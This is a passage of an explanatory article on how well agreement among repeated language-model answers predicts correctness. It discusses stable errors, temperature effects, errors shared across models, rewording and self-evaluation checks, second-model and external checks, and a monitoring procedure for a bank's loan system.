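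Using agreement to choose between models worked less well. Ding simulated a system that sent questions with low agreement to a larger model. The system's accuracy reached at most 36 percent, compared with 40 percent when mini answered every question. The larger model was no more accurate than mini, so sending it the low-agreement questions did not help.

### Agreement that comes from an answer's position

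On multiple-choice questions, repeated answers can agree on a letter because the model favours or avoids a position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions by drawing 50 answers with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two shuffled orders. If a model chose by content alone, its answer would follow the option to its new position.

GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders of the answer options on only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56 percent. After shuffling, mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent and GPT-4.1's fell from 46 to 39 percent. With so few questions, the margins of error overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Both models chose "D" only about 15 percent of the time, whichever option was there, although a quarter of the right answers were in that position in the original order.

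The order of the options cannot explain all confident errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) describes a test that presented each question eight times with the options in different orders. The language models in the main comparison were wrong on 18 to 22 percent of the questions to which they gave the same answer all eight times. For two versions of Jev, a model that selects from given options instead of writing text, the figure was 37 to 38 percent.

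### How often unanimous answers are right

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, measured both failures on easier questions. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each was true or false. They asked every question ten times, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and scored the answers against the articles' findings. Their 2025 results include three figures that are easy to confuse:

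- Accuracy was 80 percent. This is the share of all answers that were right.
- Consistency was 86.8 percent. The paper gives no formula, but the figure equals the share of hypotheses that got ten right answers (72.9 percent) plus the share that got ten wrong ones (13.9 percent). The 2024 figures add up in the same way.
- The share of hypotheses with ten right answers was 72.9 percent. This requires an answer to be both consistent and correct.

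Some press coverage gave the last figure, 73 percent, as the consistency rate. Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, uses the ambiguous wording that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately". Ammon News' *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think* turned this into a claim that ChatGPT gave consistent answers only about 73 percent of the time. The actual consistency rate was 87 percent, which includes the statements ChatGPT got wrong every time. The Ammon News wording counts those as inconsistent.

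The paper's abstract can also lead readers to confuse consistency with correctness. It describes ChatGPT's consistency as poor because ChatGPT gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. But on about half of those, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times, so it was perfectly consistent.

In the published figures, GPT-5 mini was right 84 percent of the time when its ten answers to a hypothesis were identical. On the remaining hypotheses it was right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. About 70 percent of all its wrong answers were stable errors.

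Many of these errors probably come from a tendency to answer "true". GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the research had not supported. Its overall accuracy of 80 percent was possible only if the research had supported at least 76 percent of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76 percent with perfect consistency. The reference answers are also imperfect. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a study that finds no support for a hypothesis does not prove it false.

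The contract study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues allows the same calculation for newer models. The table covers the study's 93 additional contracts, with invalid replies counted as wrong.

| Model and task | Questions with unanimous answers | Right when unanimous | Right runs on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, hypotheses | 80% | 83% | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini, hypotheses | 87% | 84% | 54% |
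| Jev, contracts | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, contracts | 83% | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, contracts | 77% | 89% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, contracts | 82% | 92% | 51% |

In every row, unanimous answers were much more reliable than the others, so someone who can check only some answers should start with those that vary. But between 8 and 20 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong, which is too many to leave them unchecked in work such as contract review. Jev gave unanimous answers most often, and its unanimous answers were the least accurate.

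Unanimous answers can be far more reliable than this on a test that is easy for models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the US law school admission test and collected five answers to each question from each model. The six stronger models gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97 percent of the 77 questions from an April 2025 test. Ku reports that their few errors recurred in all five samples. Accordingly, a majority vote did not change the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

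Ku extends this claim to a larger set of 1,037 questions, but the results there do not support it. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and the majority vote corrected 18 of them, so those 18 cannot have been stable errors. The vote also corrected 14 of about 25 errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 9 of about 30 for DeepSeek-R1.

After voting, GPT-5 was wrong on about ten questions. Its answers were unanimous on about 962 questions, so at least 99 percent of the unanimous answers were right. This high accuracy mostly reflects how easy the test was for GPT-5, since 97 percent of its first answers were also right.

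Runs can agree completely on an answer that shares nothing with the reference answer. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity and asked them to select genes by stated rules. The reference lists came from DESeq2, a standard statistical program. Riasat ran each task ten times and compared lists with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. A value of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have no genes in common.

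| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select genes that pass a strict significance threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Select genes that pass only a looser threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Pick the top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The table shows overlap with the reference. Overlap between repeated runs was near-perfect throughout, and exactly 1.00 for all three models on the third task. So GPT-5.2 gave the same list of borderline genes every time, though few of those genes belonged on it.

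Claude's zeros are harder to interpret. Riasat notes that a zero can mean either an empty list or a list of the wrong genes. In another task, which required only a simple filter, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. It may not have read the table properly, so the three zeros could come from one repeated fault in handling the input. The study covers only one dataset, so it shows that perfect stability and zero overlap can occur together, but not how often.

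### Temperature changes agreement more than accuracy

Changing the temperature can change agreement a great deal while barely affecting accuracy. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to predict real-world events. They asked it 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, average agreement fell from 66 to 30 percent, while accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 37 percent. Above that temperature, accuracy fell too.

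At the upper end, the accuracy figure is higher than the agreement figure, although accuracy cannot exceed agreement, possibly because the software was stricter when grouping matching answers than when grading them. That would make agreement look too low, but it would not by itself explain why agreement fell so far as the temperature rose.

Other models show similar results. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four recent open models on 1,094 questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for each model. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made outputs more consistent, but found no clear relation between temperature and accuracy.

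Lowering the temperature can raise agreement without changing accuracy. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives its most likely answer with probability 0.7 on each of two questions. That answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second, where the only other answer the model gives is the right one. Average accuracy is then (0.7 + 0.3)/2, or 50 percent. Near temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so accuracy is (1 + 0)/2, which is still 50 percent, but agreement rises from about 0.7 to 1.

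Lowering the temperature can also make agreement less informative. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each question in a general knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures. They called an answer consistent if at least nine of the ten runs gave it. The table shows results for three models at the lowest and highest temperatures.

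| Model | Temperature | Consistent answers | Right when consistent | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |

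At the higher temperature, fewer answers were consistent, but the consistent ones were more often right. The difference was large for the small Llama model and slight for the two larger models.

The softmax formula explains why agreement between answers is less informative at low temperatures. Suppose an answer has one rival and a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. It will appear in at least nine of ten samples about 38 percent of the time. At temperature 0.3, its probability rises to 0.99, and it almost always reaches nine of ten. An answer that already had a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 almost always reaches nine at both settings, so agreement at the low temperature barely distinguishes the two answers. A bank that lowers the temperature to get steadier loan recommendations will therefore find it harder to tell which ones need a second look.

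A temperature setting may also have no effect. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting without an error message but ignores it. A researcher who sets the temperature of such a model to zero and still sees varied answers could wrongly attribute the variation to rounding.

### A strong correlation in newer models

*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an exploratory post by an engineering leader, reports a very strong relation between the stability of answers and their accuracy, unlike studies that find a weak one. The author asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast for the total playing time, in hours, of one season in each of eight sports leagues. Each model could search the web and answered each question five times. The author ran the whole test twice, which gave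 64 groups of five answers. Stability explained 94 percent of the variance in average accuracy (R² = 0.94).

Much of the correlation between stability and accuracy follows from the scoring method. An answer's accuracy is 1 minus its relative error, so an answer that is 30 percent too low scores 70 percent. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the five answers divided by their mean. If the true figure is 100 hours and the answers are 100, 100, 100, 100 and 70, average accuracy is 94 percent and stability is about 87 percent. If the last answer is 50 instead, accuracy falls to 90 percent and stability to about 78 percent. One bad answer among four good ones lowers both scores in almost fixed proportion, so the scores will correlate strongly whenever most errors are isolated.

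The correlation weakens where the model repeats the same error across answers. Four of the five groups farthest from the trend were more stable than accurate, and all five concerned the two leagues with the least web coverage. In some of those groups, the model had not found the number of games and guessed too high every time. The result therefore supports using variation to find occasional numerical errors, but it does not show that a consistent figure is correct.

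Agreement also predicted correctness well on harder questions in Ding's small check on Claude models, where the rank correlation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.74.

### Why the correlation differs between studies

The mix of stable and variable errors has the most direct effect on how well agreement predicts correctness, as the AUROC formula for mixed errors implies. In the contract study, unanimous answers were more accurate than the average reply for all four models, and the gain was larger for the two models with smaller shares of stable errors. Stable errors made up 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's wrong or invalid replies, and its gain was 7 percentage points. The corresponding figures were 43 percent and 9 points for GPT-5.6-Terra, 61 percent and 5 points for Gemini-3.5-Flash, and 74 percent and 4 points for Jev.

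Reasoning can change this mix. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves their parameters unchanged. Each model answered each question from five benchmarks eight times. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For example, if six runs are wrong, four with one answer and two with another, 7 of the 15 pairs match, or 47 percent.

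Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on a set of open-ended maths problems, the rate rose from 38 to 51 percent. With reasoning on, the models made errors on fewer and probably harder questions, which alone could have raised the rate. But the difference remained in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which both modes made at least two errors. Reasoning also made the models far more accurate, reducing the average share of questions that most runs got wrong from 37 to 14 percent. A reasoning model can therefore be right more often and still make errors that are harder to find by comparing runs.

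Ceiling effects can hide the relation between agreement and correctness or make it look weaker, because agreement cannot rank answers when it is nearly the same for all of them. GPT-4.1's agreement was at least 0.8 on 77 percent of GPQA questions, which leaves little room to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In Riasat's third task, stability was 1.00 for every model, so its correlation with accuracy is undefined.

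High accuracy creates a similar problem for studies that judge agreement by the gains from majority voting. On the maths problems, voting over eight runs raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning models Althoubi tested and by 3.5 points for the four without reasoning. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in each group, but the reasoning models gained fewer points because they had fewer errors to correct.

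How well agreement predicts correctness also depends on the answer format, because wrong answers match by chance far more often on GPQA than on AIME. Ding's correlations with majority correctness were 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues examined this difference by predicting how strongly 50 runs would agree on a wrong answer, using only the wrong answers the model gave to the same question when others ran the test. The prediction accounted for 81 to 93 percent of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. So on GPQA the model mostly chose the same wrong option whoever ran the test, while on AIME its most common wrong answer depended more on who ran it. Different prompts may explain part of this. When the researchers tested five open models under one fixed procedure, the same kind of prediction accounted for nearly all the agreement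 on both benchmarks.

Studies also differ in whether they score single runs or majorities. The accuracy of single runs (sample accuracy) rises with agreement when the majority is right and tends to fall when it is wrong, so its correlation with agreement depends heavily on how often majorities are right. Ding's GPQA results fit this. For nano, whose majority was right on 40 percent of questions, agreement had a correlation of 0.12 with sample accuracy and 0.21 with majority correctness. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, whose majority was right on 58 percent, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.38. Papers that report only one of these correlations are hard to compare with papers that report only the other.

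The same level of agreement is weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports how often eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, and how often the agreed answer was wrong.

| Medical test | Questions with unanimous answers | Wrong when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
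| MedXpertQA, expert level | 29% | 79.0% |

Unanimity was rarer on the expert-level test, so lower agreement was some warning that the questions were hard. But when all eight answers agreed, they were wrong nearly four times out of five. A hospital that chose its agreement threshold using the first three tests would expect about one in six accepted answers to be wrong, which is far too low an error rate for the cases where doctors most need help.

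## Checks that can find a stable error

A check can find a stable error only if it adds evidence that repeated runs of one prompt don't contain. The table lists four kinds of check, starting with the one that adds the least evidence.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The same question in other words or another language | Whether the answer changes | Errors tied to the subject, not the wording |
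| Self-evaluation | The model's own answer | The model's verdict on it | Errors that affect judging as well as writing |
| Second model | Another model's answer, or its reaction to the first answer | Agreement, or a suspicion score | Errors that both models make |
| Outside source | A document, database, calculation or expert label | Match, conflict or no entry | Errors in the source, or in how someone reads or applies it |

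### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four tests. They kept a rewording only if its vocabulary differed enough from the original's, GPT-4.1-mini classified the two as having the same meaning, and an inference model classified them as entailing each other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the software 92 to 98 percent of the time. Thirteen models then answered every version with random sampling turned off, so most differences between a model's answers came from the wording. The table shows how often rewording helped GPT-4.1.

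| Test | Right in the original wording | Of the rest, right in at least one rewording |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| TruthfulQA, popular misconceptions | 76.3% | 44.8% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 94.0% | 48.3% |

"The rest" includes questions that GPT-4.1 declined to answer. On SimpleQA, four out of five of these never got a correct answer. The study graded factual answers only as right, wrong or not attempted, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers stayed the same and how many changed to a different wrong answer.

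A deep misconception survives rewording because the new question must still ask for the same fact about the same subject. If a model has learned the wrong birth year for someone, it will give that year in answer to both "When was she born?" and "What is her year of birth?" In the loan example, if the second model misreads the payslip's layout, any question about income will make it read the same payslip again.

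A popular misconception may not persist when the question is reworded. GPT-4.1 recovered from more of its failures on TruthfulQA than on SimpleQA, probably because its training data contained both the myths and their corrections, and the wording affected which one the model gave. Rewording can't help a model recall an obscure fact it never learned.

The number of rewordings also matters. If a model answers only 17 percent of a question's rewordings correctly, as Gemma did for the median semantic illusion, it would get all of eight rewordings wrong about 23 percent of the time (0.83⁸).

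Some errors remain when a question is translated into another language. *FirmCORe* (2026) tested models on business questions in two languages. The small model Gemma3-12B gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 38.8 percent of question pairs and two different wrong answers for another 43.3 percent. Comparing the two answers would therefore have missed almost half of the cases in which both were wrong.

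Rewording also raises false alarms. GPT-4.1 answered every version correctly for only 25.0 percent of SimpleQA questions, so about a third of its originally correct answers failed in at least one version. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but cause errors. On three tests, one such rewording made GPT-5 wrong on 6 to 10 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. When five were tried, at least one made it wrong on 15 to 26 percent. Ordinary rewordings would probably cause GPT-5 fewer errors, but a changed answer is still only a reason to look further, since the original may have been right.

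Faghih and colleagues also tried a version that takes less compute, in which the model rewords the question itself before giving one final answer. They report that right answers rose for six of seven models. Wrong answers also rose for six of the seven, because the models declined fewer questions, so the method is a poor choice for reducing errors. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent.

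### Asking the model to judge its own answer

A model can review its own work by taking the question and its answer as input and returning a verdict or a probability that the answer is right. This can catch slips, such as a sum that the model gets wrong while writing but right when it checks. But the review adds no new facts, so a false association that produced the answer can also lead the model to approve it. That would help explain why, in the tests by Tan and colleagues, the probability a model gave to "True" when judging its own answer was a weak indicator of stable errors.

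A model's stated confidence is not much better. In *FirmCORe*, Qwen3.6-27B marked 90 percent of its answers in Chinese as high-confidence, and 32 percent of those were wrong. Ding tested three signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Their rank correlations with a correct majority answer were 0.31 for agreement between runs, 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to "True". Fifty questions are too few to rank the three signals, but none would be safe to rely on alone.

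In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models listed what was on a screen and then edited their own lists. This review added almost nothing, because the models confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. If a reviewer approves 90 percent of true entries and 90 percent of false ones, its approval doesn't change the odds that an entry is true. On another set of images, however, self-review significantly helped two of three models.

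Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied whether models apply a concept in the same way when they write and when they evaluate. They ran twelve kinds of test on ten models, covering 491 concepts. In one, a model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve the edited question. In another, the model gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid. Some tests are easier to pass by luck, so the researchers adjusted each agreement rate C for the rate p expected by chance:

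adjusted agreement = (C − p)/(1 − p).

With a yes-or-no verdict, p is 0.5, so a raw rate of 0.9 becomes 0.8.

They then compared these scores with a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher agreement between writing and evaluating reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on a medical exam. They estimate that a rise of 0.2 in adjusted agreement multiplies the odds of reproducing a mistake by about 1.25, which would raise a 30 percent chance to roughly 35 percent.

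The study compared only ten models, and the pattern between them doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict which concepts it got wrong (p = 0.66), so a doctor can't use the score to decide which answer to distrust. The link between models also weakened substantially when the researchers left out one test, on answers with incomplete reasoning. Another possible explanation is that some models approve almost anything. Such a model would score well whenever the expected verdict is "yes" and would also approve its own mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. The finding is still a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as independent confirmation.

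### Comparing the answer with a second model

A second model has different training and sometimes different knowledge. The simplest check is to ask both models the same question and flag the answer if they disagree. *From Seeing to Reporting* tested this on tasks where a model has to click on the right part of an image. When called a second time, the same model repeated 64 to 83 percent of its errors. Comparing two of GPT-6.1's clicks exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing its click with another model's exposed 14 and missed nine. That is a large difference, though it comes from a small number of errors.

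*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes running the first model's answer through the second model and measuring how improbable the answer's tokens are under the second model. High improbability suggests an error. The method needs no labelled examples and only a single pass through the second model, which doesn't have to generate its own answer.

Tan and colleagues went further and used the second model's internal states. Their cross-model probe works as follows:

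1. Collect answers from the first model and label them right or wrong.
2. Record the first model's internal states for each answer, and train a small classifier on them to predict errors.
3. Give the question and the answer to a second model, record its internal states, and train another small classifier on those.
4. Combine the two error scores, s₁ and s₂, into (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that works best on a separate set of answers.

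The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

| Errors tested | Classifiers trained on | First model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | The same set of questions | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Stable | The other set | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Inconsistent | The same set of questions | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Inconsistent | The other set | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The second model helped more with stable errors than with inconsistent ones, which is expected if the two models tend to make different stable errors. With a score of 0.86, the probe still ranks a stable error as less likely to be wrong than a correct answer in about one out of seven pairs.

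Tan and colleagues also varied the second model for one case, stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. Qwen's classifier alone scored 0.825. A classifier on the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.813, but the two together reached 0.845, so each detected errors that the other missed. With Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, its classifier scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination with Qwen's. Nearly all of the benefit came from the second model, which is useful for a company that cannot inspect its main model. The company would still need a second model whose internal states it can read, and enough labelled answers to train the classifier.

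### Consulting a second model only when needed

Running a large second model on every question is expensive. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tried to reduce the cost. They first trained a neural network to get as much as possible out of the similarities between a model's own runs, and found that existing methods already came close to its performance. More elaborate formulas applied to the same runs therefore had little left to gain, so they turned to a second model and consulted it selectively:

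1. Draw ten answers from the first model and compute how much they differ in meaning, on average.
2. If they differ very little, accept the answer. If they differ a lot, flag it.
3. If they fall in between, draw ten answers from a second model and flag the original if the two sets differ too much.

The weakness is in the second step. Ten runs that repeat a stable error hardly differ, so the method accepts the error without querying the second model. It saves money by assuming that consistent answers are usually right, which is often true, but it skips the cases that most need a second model.

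The savings were also modest. Running Llama-3-70B as the second model on every question improved the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, but keeping 95 percent of that gain still required running it on 72 to 87 percent of questions. Xue and colleagues don't report stable errors separately, but a team that mainly wants to find them should reverse the priority and use the second model to check answers that agree, since answers that vary are already suspect.

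### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. The evidence on how often models share errors seems to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors recurred in Llama-3.1-70B, while other researchers report 50 percent or more.

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, Ding shuffled the wrong answers between questions, which preserves each model's preference for certain letters.

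| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The first two results are statistically significant, but the third is not (p = 0.07). Ding calls the comparison exploratory because the Claude models had only ten runs per question and there was no control over their temperature.

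Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, which makes two leading models less useful as checks on each other.

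Much of the gap between 9.6 percent and these figures comes from differences in what the studies count. The percentages for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 vary considerably with the denominator. The last two rows are estimates based on the models' overall accuracy.

| Questions counted | Share with the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| GPT-4.1 wrong | 10 of about 24 (42%) |
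| At least one model wrong | 10 of about 27 (37%) |

Tan and colleagues' figure is closest to the middle row, because it starts from all of one model's errors, whether or not the other model was right. It is stricter than that row because it counts an error only if the second model repeats it in every run. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applies a measure like the last row's to pairs of individual runs. The middle row is the relevant one for a company that wants to know how many errors a second model would miss.

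Wrong answers also match by chance more often when there are fewer options. Over 80 percent of the HuggingFace questions had ten options, which helps explain why wrong answers matched less often there than on Helm. The models in Tan and colleagues' study answered trivia and science questions in free text, so accidental matches would have been rare.

A shared preference for certain answer letters could also produce matching answers on multiple-choice tests, but it probably explains few of them. Ding's estimate of chance agreement already allows for it. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models apart from overall skill, but this result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

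The difficulty of the questions and the choice of models also differ. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen with a much larger model, which may have known more of the answers. GPQA is hard enough that both models often fail. GPQA's answer key also has errors, which make good models appear to share a mistake. All four models in Ding's comparison missed six of the 46 questions. On one of these, the answer in the key is B, and every model answered D.

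Models also share errors outside multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a forecast's error depends on the outcome as well as the forecast. If three ideal forecasters each give a 30 percent chance to an event that then happens, all three are off by 70 points, though none has made a mistake. The clicking test avoids this difficulty. In that test, the second model missed 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors (39 percent).

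The 9.6 percent figure therefore looks like the low end, and it comes from one pair of older models answering fairly easy open questions. A direct test would give the same pairs of models the same questions in both formats and count stable errors in each. Until someone does that, it's safer to assume that a second model will catch many stable errors but miss a substantial share.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model, the judge, supplies the answer key for another. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the judge gets 80 right, including those 60. The judge is then also wrong on 20 of the 40 questions the model missed. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of these, the judge marks those 12 as correct and the model appears to be 72 percent accurate. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this kind of inflation for models weaker than the judge. Models stronger than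 the judge scored too low, because the judge marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

### Checking against documents, databases, calculations and experts

When every model agrees on a wrong answer, only a reference answer from outside the models can establish the error. A reference answer can also improve a model judge. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier test in which experts graded more than 1,200 answers to business and finance questions. Without a reference answer, model judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves.

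A document check takes one claim and the passage that should support it, and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not mentioned". In the loan example, a program that reads the payslip would find $4,200 where the second model reported $5,200, exposing an error that all ten runs had repeated. But the program only compares the claim with the document, so if the payslip is forged or two years old, the first model's figure passes even though it is false. If the bank uses the same language model to reread the payslip, that model may repeat its mistake and confirm its own figure.

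A calculation check repeats the arithmetic or runs code. It can find errors in the arithmetic but not in the numbers it receives. In the loan example, a calculator would confirm the second model's repayment share, because the arithmetic was right and only the income was false. The bank therefore has to check the inputs before the calculation, and then check that the recommendation follows from the rule.

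A database check looks up a stored value, which can be out of date or belong to someone else. A check against a list of US presidents last updated in December 2024 would reject "Donald Trump" as the president in June 2025, although that answer is correct. As models improve, database errors cause a larger share of the mismatches. Suppose a model misstates the income of 20 applicants in 1,000, and the bank's records are out of date for 20 others. The check flags 40 applicants, but the model is right about half of them. The check also misses an error if the model's figure and the bank's record come from the same faulty source, because the two match.

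Experts can settle questions that no database covers, such as whether medical advice left out a necessary warning, but their labels are slow and expensive to collect, and experts can disagree. Xue and colleagues cite the *Nature* study of semantic entropy, in which two human graders agreed with each other 92 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4. Agreement could well be lower on legal or lending decisions that depend on judgement, and an expert's label may then record one defensible view rather than a fact.

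Answer keys can also be incomplete. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles that ask for one word to fit three clues. When the researchers reviewed answers they had marked wrong, they found some that fitted all three. They could not review all 18,866 distinct answers marked wrong, so for the models they had not already examined, they checked every answer that had come up at least six times. They then added the valid answers to the key and rescored all the models. The same method would suit other tests, because a recurring answer marked wrong may be a stable error by the models or a mistake in the key, and a person has to check the question to tell which.

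## How a monitoring scheme can report variation and error separately

A company that relies on a language model needs to know when the model's answers start to vary more and when more of them are wrong. The procedure below measures both from the same runs. It uses a fixed set of test questions with reference answers and a sample of answers from ordinary use.

1. Fix the prompt, the model version, the settings and the source documents, and log them with the date.
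2. Draw K runs for each question.
3. Extract the facts and the conclusion of each run into separate fields.
4. Report variation in wording, in facts and in conclusions as three separate figures.
5. Score the facts against a dated reference answer. Score the conclusion too if a rule determines it.
6. Check a random sample of the stable answers from ordinary use as well as the variable ones.

For the bank's loan system, step 3 produces three fields per run: monthly income, monthly repayments and recommendation. A run that leaves out the income gets the value "not stated", so that the scheme does not count an omission as agreement. The report on the first model would list ten wordings, one income figure, a six-to-four split in the recommendations and no factual errors. The report on the second model would list one recommendation and one income figure, which is false in all ten runs.

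### Logging what might have changed

If a system's answers differ between March and April, the cause could be chance, a reworded prompt, a new model version or a new document. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, sets out a protocol for testing which brands language models recommend. It splits the total variance of a result into parts:

total variance = sampling + prompt wording + model + version and time + interactions.

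More runs average out only the first part. To measure any of the others, the bank has to compare results after changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. For example, to find the effect of a new model version, it has to run the old and new versions on the same prompts and loan files.

A provider can change a system without changing its version name, for example by batching requests differently or storing the model's numbers at a different precision. Żatuchin therefore recommends comparing results from the same version across separate periods. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is one suitable way to do this. It finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of results.

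The protocol sets the number of runs from a small pilot. It uses a reliability coefficient, G, which is near 1 when the differences between questions are large compared with the noise in each question's average:

G = V_between / (V_between + V_within / n),

where V_between is the variance between questions, V_within is the variance between runs of one question, and n is the number of runs. Setting G to 0.8 gives n = 4 × V_within / V_between.

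In Żatuchin's data on 250 distinct questions, G was 0.96 with five runs, and one or two runs were enough to reach 0.8. For five versions of a single question about gifts, G with five runs was only 0.27. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 54 runs, but G's margin of error (0.00 to 0.52) is too wide to settle on a number. G was lower for the gift question because its five versions produced similar brand counts, which are harder to tell apart than the very different counts from unrelated questions. A bank that compares two phrasings of its loan prompt will likewise need more runs than one that compares loans with mortgages.

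The five datasets that Żatuchin reanalysed come from the same research group and concern brand recommendations. On three independent datasets, the protocol's predictions about reliability held in 37 of 39 cases. However, a company with which Żatuchin is affiliated sells a product based on the protocol. The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the second version withdraws that recommendation. A step in the analysis software had replaced the study's data with synthetic data. A log should therefore record the source of each reported figure as well as the model's settings.

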